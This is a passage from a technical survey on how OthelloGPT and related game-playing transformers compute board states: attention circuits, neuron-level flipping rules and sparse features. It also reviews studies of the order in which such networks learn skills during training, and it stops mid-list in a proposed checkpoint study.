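The bachelor's thesis on OthelloGPT proposes a "previous colour circuit", in which mine-heads and theirs-heads copy the colour of each square from earlier moves. The MLP then only has to add the new disc and flip the right ones. Because the heads attend to many positions at once, the copied colour is a weighted average over roughly the last ten moves, with less weight on older moves because the heads attend to them less. A square's colour also gets more weight at a position where the square has just flipped.

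To check this against the weights, the student multiplied the probe directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped" by the heads' OV matrices and compared the results with the direction for colour. The results largely matched the hypothesis, and the "flipped" direction had the largest effect on the colour written. The student had also expected heads that write "mine" to write "not flipped", but was surprised by this part of the results. One possible reason is that at this stage "mine" discs are the ones that the latest move may have flipped.

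In the thesis's example, Black flips D4 at move 17 and White flips it back at move 20. (The thesis counts squares and moves from 0, so it calls the square D3 and the positions 16 and 19.) After layer 0, the rough board at move 19 wrongly shows D4 as white. At move 20, the attention heads in layer 1 write that D4 is black, which was correct before White's latest move, and move 17 influences this most. The MLP in the same layer then accounts for the flip by changing D4 to white. The label at move 20 therefore changes from "theirs" (white) to "mine" (black) and back within one layer.

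The following numbers are invented and show how move 17 could outweigh the others. The weights combine all heads, and a positive contribution favours black:

| Move | Attention weight | D4 on the rough board | Strength of the copied signal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.30 | white | 1 | −0.30 |
| 18 | 0.25 | black | 1 | +0.25 |
| 17 | 0.20 | black, just flipped | 3 | +0.60 |
| 16 | 0.15 | white | 1 | −0.15 |
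| 15 | 0.10 | white | 1 | −0.10 |

The total is +0.30, so the heads write that D4 is black. Without the stronger signal for the flip, the total would be −0.10, and they would write white. In this example, the boards at moves 15 and 16 are correct for those moves but out of date, while the board at move 19 is wrong. A flip signal helps with both problems, and the heads can use it with a fixed attention pattern.

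The student also found that heads in the first four layers write colours for different regions of the board. This makes sense because one head lacks the capacity to pass on both a colour and a separate flip signal for all 64 squares.

### How closely the average matches the real heads

To test the circuit on 64,000 games, the student kept only the components of the residual stream along the directions for "flipped", "mine" and "theirs" and along the average residual stream. The student then ran the attention layer on this reduced input and checked, for every occupied square, whether a probe on the layer's output gave the same colour as with the full input.

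The colours agreed in 81.8% of cases, and in 76.8% with only the flip signal. Agreement depended strongly on the layer, the move number and whether the square was on the edge of the board, reaching 97% for some combinations of these.

These figures measure how often the reduced version writes the same colour as the real attention layer, even when that colour is wrong, rather than how often the network gets the board right. Guessing between two colours would already achieve at least 50%, so 81.8% leaves a good deal unexplained. The student forgot to include a direction for newly placed discs, which could account for part of the shortfall. The student regards the circuit as a rough approximation of something more complicated.

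The result for flips alone is more surprising because it suggests that information about recent flips determines most of what the heads write about colour. But the "flipped" direction probably overlaps with the one for "theirs", so it may also contain some information about colour. Repeating the test with this overlap removed would give a better estimate of what the flip signal contributes. The student removed it when mapping which regions the heads cover, but does not report doing so for the 76.8%.

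### Accuracy by layer and move number

The student also plotted how accurately probes read disc colours after each layer and each move. In every layer, the probes are very accurate up to some point in the game and then become less accurate.

We would expect this if the network builds each board from earlier ones, because errors would accumulate over more moves. But the strictest versions of that idea predict too low an overall accuracy. If the network combined blocks that doubled in length, only the boards up to move 4 would have to be correct after layer 1. If later boards were no better than the board without flips, the network would get about two thirds of all discs right, but the probes described earlier get about 90% right at this stage. Strict replay, in which each layer adds one more correct board, fails for the same reason. Later boards must therefore be fairly accurate before they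 are exact.

The evidence therefore favours the method that starts from an approximate board and improves it in every layer, with one change. In the simple version, each layer fetches the board from the previous move. In the previous colour circuit, it fetches a weighted average of several earlier boards:

$$B_t^{(l)}=F\!\left(\sum_{k\ge1}w_k\,B_{t-k}^{(l-1)},\;m_t\right)$$

As before, $B_t^{(l)}$ is the board at move $t$ after layer $l$, $m_t$ is the move and $F$ is the rule for flipping discs. The weights $w_k$ fall with distance, and the boards include the stronger signals for recent flips. This approximates the last-flip method without heads that search for the right move in each game.

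The MLPs may still use local rules to compute $F$, and local rules may also be a separate source of information about the board. These rules could also become less accurate as the game goes on, because later boards depend on more moves and contain more varied arrangements. To separate these explanations, one could introduce an error into the board at move 10 after one layer and see whether it spreads to moves 11 and 12 in the next layer. The error should spread if the network builds boards from earlier boards, but much less if it computes them mainly from the list of moves.

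### The same question in chess

In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess transcripts computes the board. Chess differs from Othello in that pieces never change colour, so the contents of a square usually depend only on the last move that started or ended there. Copying from that move would be enough if the transcript gave both squares, but standard chess notation usually gives only the piece and its destination. After "Nf3", the network has to determine which knight moved, which requires at least part of the previous board. Averaging over recent moves would also be riskier than in Othello, because an outdated signal could put the same piece on two squares.

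### What these studies test causally

Most of this evidence comes from attribution, which divides an activation into the parts that produced it. He et al. deliberately avoided interventions because removing a component may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, and other components may compensate for the loss. For the OV circuit, attribution should give the same result as removing a feature and recalculating only the next step, since that step is linear once the attention weights are fixed.

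The two methods can differ for MLPs, so He and colleagues compared them on 180 features from 10 games. They used each method to list the five most important inputs to each feature. The number of inputs on both lists, divided by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists, averaged 0.68, which is about what one gets when four of the five agree. This supports the attributions as descriptions of single steps, but it does not show whether the network's next move depends on them.

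Nanda and colleagues changed the input by replacing a move, so their result for occupied squares is causal up to the output of the heads. In the thesis, the student also intervened, by reducing the residual stream to a few directions, which shows how far those directions are enough to reproduce the colours that the attention layer writes. But they measured the effect with a probe right after that layer and did not check which moves the network then predicted.

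Nanda and colleagues changed the network's predicted moves by editing the "flipped" direction at the current position. These edits show that the network uses information about flips there, but they don't test whether attention heads copy that information from earlier positions.

A direct test would change only what the heads copy. In the D4 example, one could remove the flip signal for D4 from what the heads read at move 17 and leave the residual stream at move 19 untouched. If the previous colour circuit is right, D4 should more often appear white at move 19, and the predictions should shift towards moves that are legal when D4 is white. If the predictions stayed the same, the network would either have another way to find the colour or have recovered it in a later layer. Repeating the edit across several layers could distinguish between the two.

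## How neurons flip discs after attention

Attention heads can supply the colours from the previous board, but another component has to work out which discs the new move outflanks. In the example from the bachelor's thesis, the heads in layer 1 represented D4 as black and the MLP changed it to white. The student traced this change to a single neuron. Its weights suggest that it fires when a player fills F6, G7 or H8, C3 already has that player's colour, and the discs between them, including D4, have to flip.

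### Combining three squares

Recognising even the shortest flip means combining facts about three squares, which takes a non-linear function like the one in an MLP neuron. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for each fact that is true and 0 for each that is false. Then

$$\max(0,\;a+b+c-2.5)$$

is 0.5 when all three are true and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this an AND gate. (OthelloGPT's neurons use a smoother function than this one.)

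He and colleagues found what looks like an AND gate in their 6-layer network. In the example described earlier, where White's discs on B5 and D3 enclose C4, a feature in layer 1's MLP output represents C4 as white. The three features that contribute most to it come from layer 0's heads. Each represents one of the discs on B5, C4 and D3, including who played it. At this early stage, the network uses who played a disc in place of its colour, which works here because the three moves were consecutive.

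To find these contributors, He and colleagues had to get around the MLP's non-linearity. The activation function has the form $z\,\sigma(z)$, so they kept $\sigma$ at the value it had in that game and treated the rest as linear:

$$c_k=w^{\top}W_{\text{out}}\big[(W_{\text{in}}f_k)\odot\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $f_k$ is the part of it that comes from feature $k$, $w$ reads off the output feature, and $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron. The result measures how much each input feature contributed, but a plain sum of three features could have the same three contributors. To establish an AND gate, one would have to remove each input feature in turn and check that the output feature disappears.

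The formula also misses inputs that strengthen a feature by silencing a neuron that would have weakened it, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It misses them because $\sigma$ is close to zero for a silenced neuron. The flipping rule that researchers have traced most closely in OthelloGPT works partly by silencing such neurons.

### A rule for one line of squares

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, investigated how the network decides whether a disc is "mine" or "theirs". One of their companion notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts from the sixth move of a game, in which a player fills A4. After layer 0, a probe gives "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for C4. After layer 1, it correctly gives "theirs". Along the direction for "C4 is mine", layer 1's MLP contributes −0.77, while the heads in that layer contribute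 +0.19 and so push slightly the wrong way. (Lin and colleagues letter the rows and count the columns from 0, but in either notation A4 to D4 is a line from the edge to a central square.)

Neuron 421 in layer 1, or L1N421 for short, accounts for about 37% of the change. When it fires, it shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It does so under the following conditions:

1. The token A4 excites L1N421, both directly and through a layer 0 neuron, L0N260. The note on blank squares, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, found one such "move detector" in layer 0 for every playable square, which fires only when a player has just filled that square.
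2. The same token also excites another layer 0 neuron, L0N377, which inhibits L1N421.
3. If B4 came earlier in the transcript, heads 1, 4 and 5 in layer 0 carry a negative signal from that position, which keeps L0N377 silent. L1N421 can then fire.
4. If B4 is still empty, that signal is missing. L0N377 fires, and its effect on L1N421 outweighs that of L0N260.

The disc on B4 therefore helps L1N421 fire by silencing the neuron that would otherwise stop it from firing. He and colleagues' formula would not capture this effect. L1N421 also does not fire if C4 is empty, presumably through a similar mechanism that the note does not trace. The rule needs no condition on D4 because the central squares are never empty.

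Filling A4 does not guarantee that this line flips, because the move may outflank discs along the edge or on a diagonal instead. The note compares the rule with the true board in 50 games:

| When a player fills A4 | Games | L0N377 | L1N421 | Push towards "theirs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both end up as "theirs" | 37 | silent | fires | correct |
| B4 and C4 are occupied, but at least one is "mine" | 7 | silent | fires | wrong |
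| B4 is empty | 5 | fires | silent | none |
| C4 is empty | 1 | silent | silent | none |

Cao and colleagues describe this as a circuit for the outflanking rule, but it doesn't use the discs' colours. It relies on the line usually having just flipped when A4, B4 and C4 are all occupied and A4 is the newest. The line had just flipped in 37 of the 44 games (84%) in which the neuron fired. In the other seven, the probe showed the right colours by layer 4, so later layers evidently correct the mistake, though the note doesn't identify what corrects it.

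The rule also explains only part of the change in C4. About 60% of L1N421's activation comes from the token A4, so A4's effect through this neuron accounts for 20 to 25% of the change. Most of the remaining activation comes from layer 0's heads, and the author did not try to interpret it. Two other neurons in layer 1 supply a further 30% of the MLP's contribution. They also fire rarely and move several squares in the same line towards "theirs". All of these figures come from attribution. A simple test of L1N421's importance would be to remove it and check whether C4 stays undecided for longer.

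### From one rule to a bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that OthelloGPT computes the board with a "bag" of many independent rules like this one, each covering a small part of the board and often wrong by itself. They cannot rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

Part of their evidence is that the probe's reading of a square often swings back and forth in layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if imperfect rules kept adding to and cancelling one another. This evidence is fairly weak. They used a probe trained on layer 6 for all layers, and mention that separate probes might give different results. The previous colour circuit also makes the reading swing, since the heads write an old colour and the MLP then changes it.

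Lin and colleagues have much broader evidence for the rules that pick out legal moves. They count 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, one for each combination of square, direction and number of discs outflanked. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each respond to patterns for a single move cover 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99, and 90.6% with a score above 0.9. The real coverage may be higher, because the total includes 76 patterns that start from one of the four central squares, where nobody can play. If the percentages are shares of that total, the neurons cover up to 81% and 98% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

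The same 960 patterns describe every possible flip along a single line, with the new disc in place of the empty square. Each layer of OthelloGPT has 2,048 neurons, enough to store each flip as a separate rule. Flipping discs exactly is hard mainly because an exact rule needs the current colours, which the early layers don't yet have.

Ablating the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, and raised that of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, perhaps because several neurons cover the same pattern. In layer 7, ablation instead raised the move's probability by an average of 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that these neurons lower the probabilities of legal moves so that all of them end up equally likely, as in the training games. They also found "clock neurons", which respond to the move number regardless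 of the moves played. These could help the model predict corner moves, for example, since corners can't be filled in the first few moves.

### An ablation test of flipping rules

The bachelor's thesis tried to test directly whether individual neurons flip discs. Each rule in this test specified a direction, a run of one to six "mine" discs that have to flip, and a disc at the end of the run that is already "theirs". A neuron was assigned to a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. Most rules had few or no neurons, but some had many, especially in later layers.

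For each move, a program then determined which rules applied, kept the neurons assigned to them and set every other neuron in the layer to its average activation. The student checked whether the squares whose "flipped" reading changed in that layer of the complete network changed in the same way in the reduced network. For comparison, the student also set every neuron in the layer to its average.

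Keeping the rule neurons worked no better than replacing all the neurons, except in later layers. The improvement there may only reflect how many neurons were left unchanged. Keeping an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would have been a useful control.

The student had expected a good result and calls the actual result mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. In the thesis, the student cautions that the test covered a very specific set of rules and that the code might contain a bug, since only one example, the D4 neuron, had been checked thoroughly. The method did work for that neuron.

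The experiment's design may also have made failure likely. It kept only neurons associated with flips that really happen, so it removed neurons that correct a false "flipped", even though the score included those corrections. And if flips result from many weak contributions, as with C4, keeping a few of the contributors may not be enough to change the probe's output. The test is therefore evidence against one or two neurons performing each flip, but much weaker evidence against a collection of overlapping rules that correct one another.

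### Describing neurons with decision trees

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the true board, the latest move and the list of flipped squares. Each tree applied at most four yes-or-no tests in sequence to make a prediction. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Neurons that the trees predicted well were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network selects legal moves.

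Each path through a tree has at most four tests, so it cannot check every square in a long line. Flipping two discs involves four squares, and flipping three involves five. The trees can avoid this limit by testing whether a square has flipped, but then they no longer explain how the network determined that it had.

A neuron can also fire when a disc flips without being the one that flips it. For one square, Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose trees best matched the event "this square has just flipped". Two of them marked the disc as now "theirs", and the other two did something else related to the square.

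When Singh and colleagues replaced all the well-described neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute.

A second experiment tested single patterns. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two different three-square patterns that make it legal. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only this pattern applied with positions where only the other one did. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

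| Effect on the square's probability | Ablated pattern applies | Other pattern applies |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern than for other patterns. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved. This difference was smaller for the 12 squares around the centre, where the patterns seem to share more neurons.

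### Sparse features in a smaller network

Trees might fail partly because a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to avoid this by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, a much wider layer in which only a few features are active at once. The network plays on a 6×6 board and has 6 layers and a width of 128. Each transcoder has 8,192 features, of which about 10 to 30 are active per move in layers 0 to 4 and about 228 in layer 5. With any one MLP replaced, at least 99.29% of the network's top predictions were legal, compared with 99.62% originally.

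Zhang then fitted trees with up to ten questions to predict when each feature is active. They could draw on about 700 facts, including the most recent moves and the directions of flips:

| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
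| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, who found the clearest rules in late layers. But many well-described features in layer 0 represent simple facts about the transcript, such as which square a player has just filled or whether a given square has appeared yet. Zhang's trees could use the history of moves, while Singh and colleagues' trees used only the current board and the latest move. The two studies also differ in network size, the units they describe and how they score descriptions. In layer 5, most features with scores above 0.90 need deep trees that a person would struggle to read as a rule.

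In layer 4, most of the features without a good description appeared to compute the directions and positions of flips. Zhang also found that random forests, which combine 100 trees, rarely did much better than single trees. The list of facts is probably the main limitation, so somebody may still find simple rules for flips using facts that Zhang did not include.

Zhang tested six interventions, all in the same game. In layer 0, swapping the features for two moves made the network predict as if the other move had been played. The probability of a reply that is legal only after the other move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In layer 4, Zhang removed nine features related to an opposing disc on one square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, but the probability of moves that depend on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so most of the information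 about it survived. Removing a feature in layer 1 improved the prediction, raising the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. A bag of imperfect rules should contain some that make predictions worse in particular positions, but we can't tell from one case how common this is.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites a more general warning from the researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder can predict a network's output accurately without using the same mechanism. The risk seems greater here because Zhang trained the transcoders to preserve the network's next-move predictions, not to reproduce each MLP's output. Their features might therefore represent rules that give the same predictions but that the MLPs don't use. One proposed remedy is to train a transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input.

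### Whether rules and algorithms are rivals

By the standard mentioned earlier, a network's local rules form a compact algorithm if a short description can generate all of them. Finding many local rules therefore doesn't show that the network lacks an algorithm.

The neurons for legal moves nearly meet this standard. Their patterns are all versions of one template and together cover most of the board, though they may differ in detail.

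L1N421 looks less systematic. Lin and colleagues report that its rule does not carry over to shifted lines, but the rule can ignore D4 only because that square is always occupied, and on most shifted lines the fourth square can be empty. A fairer test is whether similar neurons exist for the seven lines produced by reflecting and rotating the board, such as the one from D1 to D4. If all seven had one, the rule would be one case of a general template, but if only some did, the network would probably have learned its rules separately.

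A network can also use both. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that heuristics and exact computation may exist side by side in language models. In OthelloGPT, the previous colour circuit could provide a general way to carry the board forward while local rules flip the discs. That combination fits the evidence better than rules or an algorithm alone, because something in the next few layers reliably repairs L1N421's mistakes.

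The one real difference is that an exact algorithm works for every legal game, while approximate rules should fail in unusual positions. Lin and colleagues suggest checking whether OthelloGPT's rare illegal moves occur in such positions. A commenter on their post guesses that a transformer given the board as an image would learn an exact method, because it would not have to reconstruct up to 60 moves in eight layers. If so, OthelloGPT's approximations result from its limited depth, not from a general tendency of training to produce heuristics.

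## What is learned in which order during training

Researchers need to run the same tests on a series of checkpoints to learn the order in which a network's abilities and internal features develop, because tests of the finished network can't reveal it. Plotting the results over training gives a curve for each ability and feature. Comparing the curves can show whether the network's rough rules came before its more systematic methods, and whether the heads that sort moves by player formed before its representation of the board.

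There seems to be no published study that follows OthelloGPT's attention heads or board probes through training. Hazineh and colleagues periodically measured the share of legal moves on 500 games during training, but they analysed heads and probes only in the finished networks. The evidence on order therefore comes from other networks, some trained on tasks close to Othello.

### Training steps, layers and moves

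"Early" can refer to training, to the layers of the network or to the moves of a game. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) is about layers, although its title suggests training. It compares what sparse autoencoders and linear probes find at different depths of one trained OthelloGPT. If a feature is clear in layer 5 but not in layer 1, the network computes it late in each prediction but may have learned it early in training.

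Li and colleagues adapted a type of plot that the AlphaZero study discussed below uses to follow concepts over training, but they varied the size of their nonlinear probes instead of the number of training epochs. Their second set of plots varied time only within a game. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares whose current state had lasted for a while, but not too long.

### Two cases with a known mechanism

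An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Anna Keller" appears in a document and "Anna" comes up again later, the head finds the earlier "Anna" and raises the probability of "Keller". *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, a list of open research problems, summarises a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which found that induction heads were mainly responsible for small two-layer models' ability to use text from more than 500 words back. The heads all formed in one sudden transition during training, which left a visible bump in the loss curve.

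The induction heads and the ability appeared together, so their timing could not show which depended on the other. The case that the ability depends on the heads is convincing because researchers already knew what an induction head computes, and the ability requires that computation. Mine-heads and theirs-heads would explain the board in OthelloGPT less completely, since sorting moves by player gives only who placed each disc, not which discs were later flipped.

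In the other case, a measure of the circuit did change first. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

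The finished network adds numbers much as one adds hours on a clock. It turns each number into angles and combines them, so that the score for an answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Every cosine is 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, and for other answers the terms tend to cancel. Because the network uses only five frequencies $k$, the clock method could be measured separately at each checkpoint. The restricted loss is computed from only the parts of the output at these five frequencies, so it falls as the method starts to work. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those parts removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

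| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The clock method therefore developed over thousands of epochs while the ordinary loss curves hardly changed. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, the networks did not grok.

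This approach is hard to repeat for OthelloGPT because it starts from a nearly complete account of the finished network. Nanda recalled on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) that he worked hard to understand the final network, and then what happened during training "just fell out". For OthelloGPT, researchers understand only parts of the network, such as the previous colour circuit, and could build only partial measures from them.

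OthelloGPT may not have a long phase of memorisation. When Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on enough data, training and test loss fell sharply together, with no gap between them. OthelloGPT is probably closer to that case, because it was trained on 20 million games and makes almost no illegal moves in openings it has never seen. Even for modular addition, their progress measures could not predict when the network would generalise.

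### Chess networks that see the board

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained sparse linear probes for many human chess concepts at every layer and at many points in training, so they could examine separately when the network learned a concept and where it computes it. According to a summary by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, AlphaZero acquired many of the concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

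The method would apply directly to OthelloGPT, but the order in which AlphaZero learned these concepts would not. AlphaZero receives the board as input and computes the concepts from it. Its training games also changed as it improved, so a concept may have appeared at a certain step because it became useful in the games at that point. OthelloGPT's games come from the same random process throughout training.

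Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 526 million chess positions. The network again received the board and the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. At the start of training, it spread its probability about evenly over all moves. In the puzzle they show, it then learned to move only its own pieces and gave almost no probability to moving a pawn that could not move. By the end, it concentrated its probability on moving one knight.

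The network first learned to choose a legal move on familiar boards, and then on unusual ones, such as boards with three white queens. After that it began to recognise all the legal moves, again on familiar boards first. Most of the change came early, in roughly the first million steps.

Part of this order follows from the definitions. A network that ranks every legal move above every illegal one must also have a legal top choice, so it cannot pass the ranking test before the top-choice test. The finding about the network's own pieces does not follow from the definitions, but the evidence for it is a single puzzle. It also has a simple explanation, since ignoring the opponent's pieces rules out many moves at once and requires only the colour of a piece and whose turn it is. A network trained on Othello transcripts may also start with rules that need little information and exclude many squares,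 but it has to work out the colours before it can use them.

### Checkers transcripts

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) is the closest published work to a checkpoint study of OthelloGPT. It trained networks on the text of 22,607 human checkers games, one character at a time. The largest network has 8 layers, a width of 512 and 25 million parameters, which is almost the same size as OthelloGPT. At eight checkpoints, the study had each network generate 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first error in each game.

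| Training steps | 8 layers: legal moves | 8 layers: fully legal games | 2 layers: legal moves | 2 layers: fully legal games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 189 | 0% | 125 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1,034 | 0% | 256 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 3,482 | 33% | 2 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 3,913 | 54% | 1 | 0% |
| 50,000 | 4,595 | 86% | 1 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 4,576 | 91% | 7 | 0% |
| 300,000 | 4,733 | 99% | 367 | 6% |
| 600,000 | 4,808 | 100% | 4,693 | 93% |

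Measured by fully legal games, the 8-layer network seems to acquire the rules suddenly after step 1,000, because a small improvement per move greatly increases the share of games without an error. At step 1,000, it was already making ten legal moves per game before its first error. If errors are equally likely at every move, about 91% of its moves were legal. A complete game has about 48 moves, so at that rate only about 1% of games (0.91⁴⁸) would be fully legal. By step 5,000, the rate had risen by less than seven percentage points, to 97.7% per move, which was enough to raise the share of fully legal games from 0% to 33%.

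The 2-layer network improved late on both measures. Between steps 100,000 and 600,000 it went from making almost no legal moves to making nearly as many as the 8-layer network, so depth affected when the ability appeared as well as how good it became. The earlier drop from 256 legal moves to 2 is harder to interpret because one wrong character ends the count. A formatting mistake at the start of each game would give the same result as having learned none of the rules.

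Joshi and colleagues trained board probes only on the finished networks. The best probe on the 8-layer network got 86.6% of squares right, compared with about 76% for random weights. Probe accuracy was 87.2% on another network, which was trained on random checkers games and generated only around 100 legal moves in its 100 games. A probe can evidently read the board fairly well from a network that plays very poorly, at least by this strict count.

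### Maps and permutations

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data contained only code numbers for the cities and answers to the questions, such as the angle formed by several cities, not the coordinates. On the angle task, the loss first plateaued while the network grouped nearby cities together. The representation then took on the layout of the map as the loss fell. A linear probe for the coordinates improved a little earlier than the answers did. After about the first 15% of training, the map hardly changed, though accuracy continued to rise.

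A city's location is a fixed fact about a token. Its better counterpart in Othello is the layout of the squares, rather than the colour of a disc, which changes during a game. Lee and colleagues found this layout in the directions that probes use. Park's result makes it plausible that OthelloGPT learns the layout early and then learns other things for most of training, but it is less informative about when the network learns to track colours.

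In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to track a changing state, the running result of a series of rearrangements. The transformers often learned a coarse fact about the state and then stopped. One network, trained on rearrangements of four objects, identified the result's parity (whether it was even or odd) with 99.67% accuracy at steps 17 to 100 of a sequence. Knowing the parity leaves 12 possible orders, and when the network got the parity right, it picked the correct order 8.28% of the time, almost exactly one in twelve. After five million updates, it could give the exact state only for about the first nine steps. Longer training had lengthened this stretch without making later answers more precise.

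The recurrent networks in the same study refined their answers in stages, but the stages were not always the same. For five objects, all three runs of one design learned parity before finer distinctions. One run of another design reached the exact state without an observable parity stage. An order seen in a single run may therefore be an accident of that run.

The transformers had only three or four layers, and Liu and colleagues' results show that deeper ones can do much better on such tasks. Still, OthelloGPT could go through a comparable stage during training, when it computes the exact board for the first few moves and only a coarse version for later moves. The natural candidate for the coarse version is the board without flips.

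### What partial knowledge of Othello would look like

One can calculate how well a network would predict moves at each of several imagined stages. The table uses the opening D3, C3, after which Black has four legal moves. It assumes that the network spreads its probability evenly over all squares it has not ruled out. The last column is a score from Chawla and colleagues,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)}$$

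where $P$ is the true distribution of next moves, $Q$ is the network's prediction and $U$ gives every token the same probability. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much worse than perfect a prediction is. The score is 0 for uniform guessing and 1 for a perfect prediction.

| Rule learned so far | Squares left | Probability on legal moves | Loss | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.7% | 4.09 | 0 |
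| Nobody plays on an occupied square | 58 | 6.9% | 4.06 | 0.01 |
| A new disc must also touch an old one | 16 | 25% | 2.77 | 0.49 |
| The move must outflank a disc for one player or the other | 9 | 44% | 2.20 | 0.70 |
| The move must outflank a disc for Black | 4 | 100% | 1.39 | 1 |

At this point in the game, the network could get almost halfway to a perfect score without knowing the colour of any disc. The first large drop in loss during training might therefore have nothing to do with flips. How much each rule helps changes late in the game. With six empty squares and three legal moves, avoiding occupied squares is enough to put 50% of the probability on legal moves.

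A checkpoint study should therefore report results by move number and by type of illegal move. If the network learns in roughly the order of the table, moves to occupied squares should disappear before moves that only the opponent could make. But it could learn the rules in a different order, or several of them at once.

### How measures create and hide jumps

In the checkers results, a strict measure makes steady progress look like a jump. The same would happen if researchers recorded how often a probe gets all 64 squares right. If errors were independent, a rise in accuracy per square from 90% to 99% would lift the share of perfect boards from 0.1% to 53%.

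Averages can make sudden learning look gradual. If OthelloGPT learned the 960 patterns for outflanking discs suddenly, each at a different time, the average over all patterns would still rise smoothly. Averaging over training runs has the same effect when the jump comes at a different training step in each run.

This may explain why researchers describe grokking so differently. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats it as an abrupt internal reorganisation that the training loss does not reveal. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that the network gradually builds a circuit and then removes memorised answers. Test accuracy changes abruptly, but the restricted loss starts to fall long before that.

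In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues divide a language model's training into stages without choosing a skill in advance. They estimate how many ways the weights can change without much effect on the loss, and use changes in this estimate to identify the stages. They then connect the stages to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure. The same method could suggest where in OthelloGPT's training to look more closely, but researchers would still need specific tests to find out what had changed.

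A measure can also stop being informative once networks score almost perfectly on it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested chess networks against opponents that make only legal moves but try to provoke illegal ones. When a network trained on 10 million random games played both sides, with its illegal moves for White corrected, it made an illegal move as Black in 17% of games. Against an opponent that always chose the move most likely to lead to an illegal reply, it did so in 97%. Such opponents could reveal differences between late OthelloGPT checkpoints that all seem to play almost perfectly.

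### A design for OthelloGPT

The study would train OthelloGPT from several random starting points and save checkpoints. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a university research group, recommend spacing checkpoints logarithmically, for instance at steps 100, 200, 400 and so on, because this captures transitions with fewer checkpoints. Some evenly spaced checkpoints would help too, because most of the 2-layer checkers network's improvement fell between its last two checkpoints, which were 300,000 steps apart.

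Each checkpoint needs at least four measurements:

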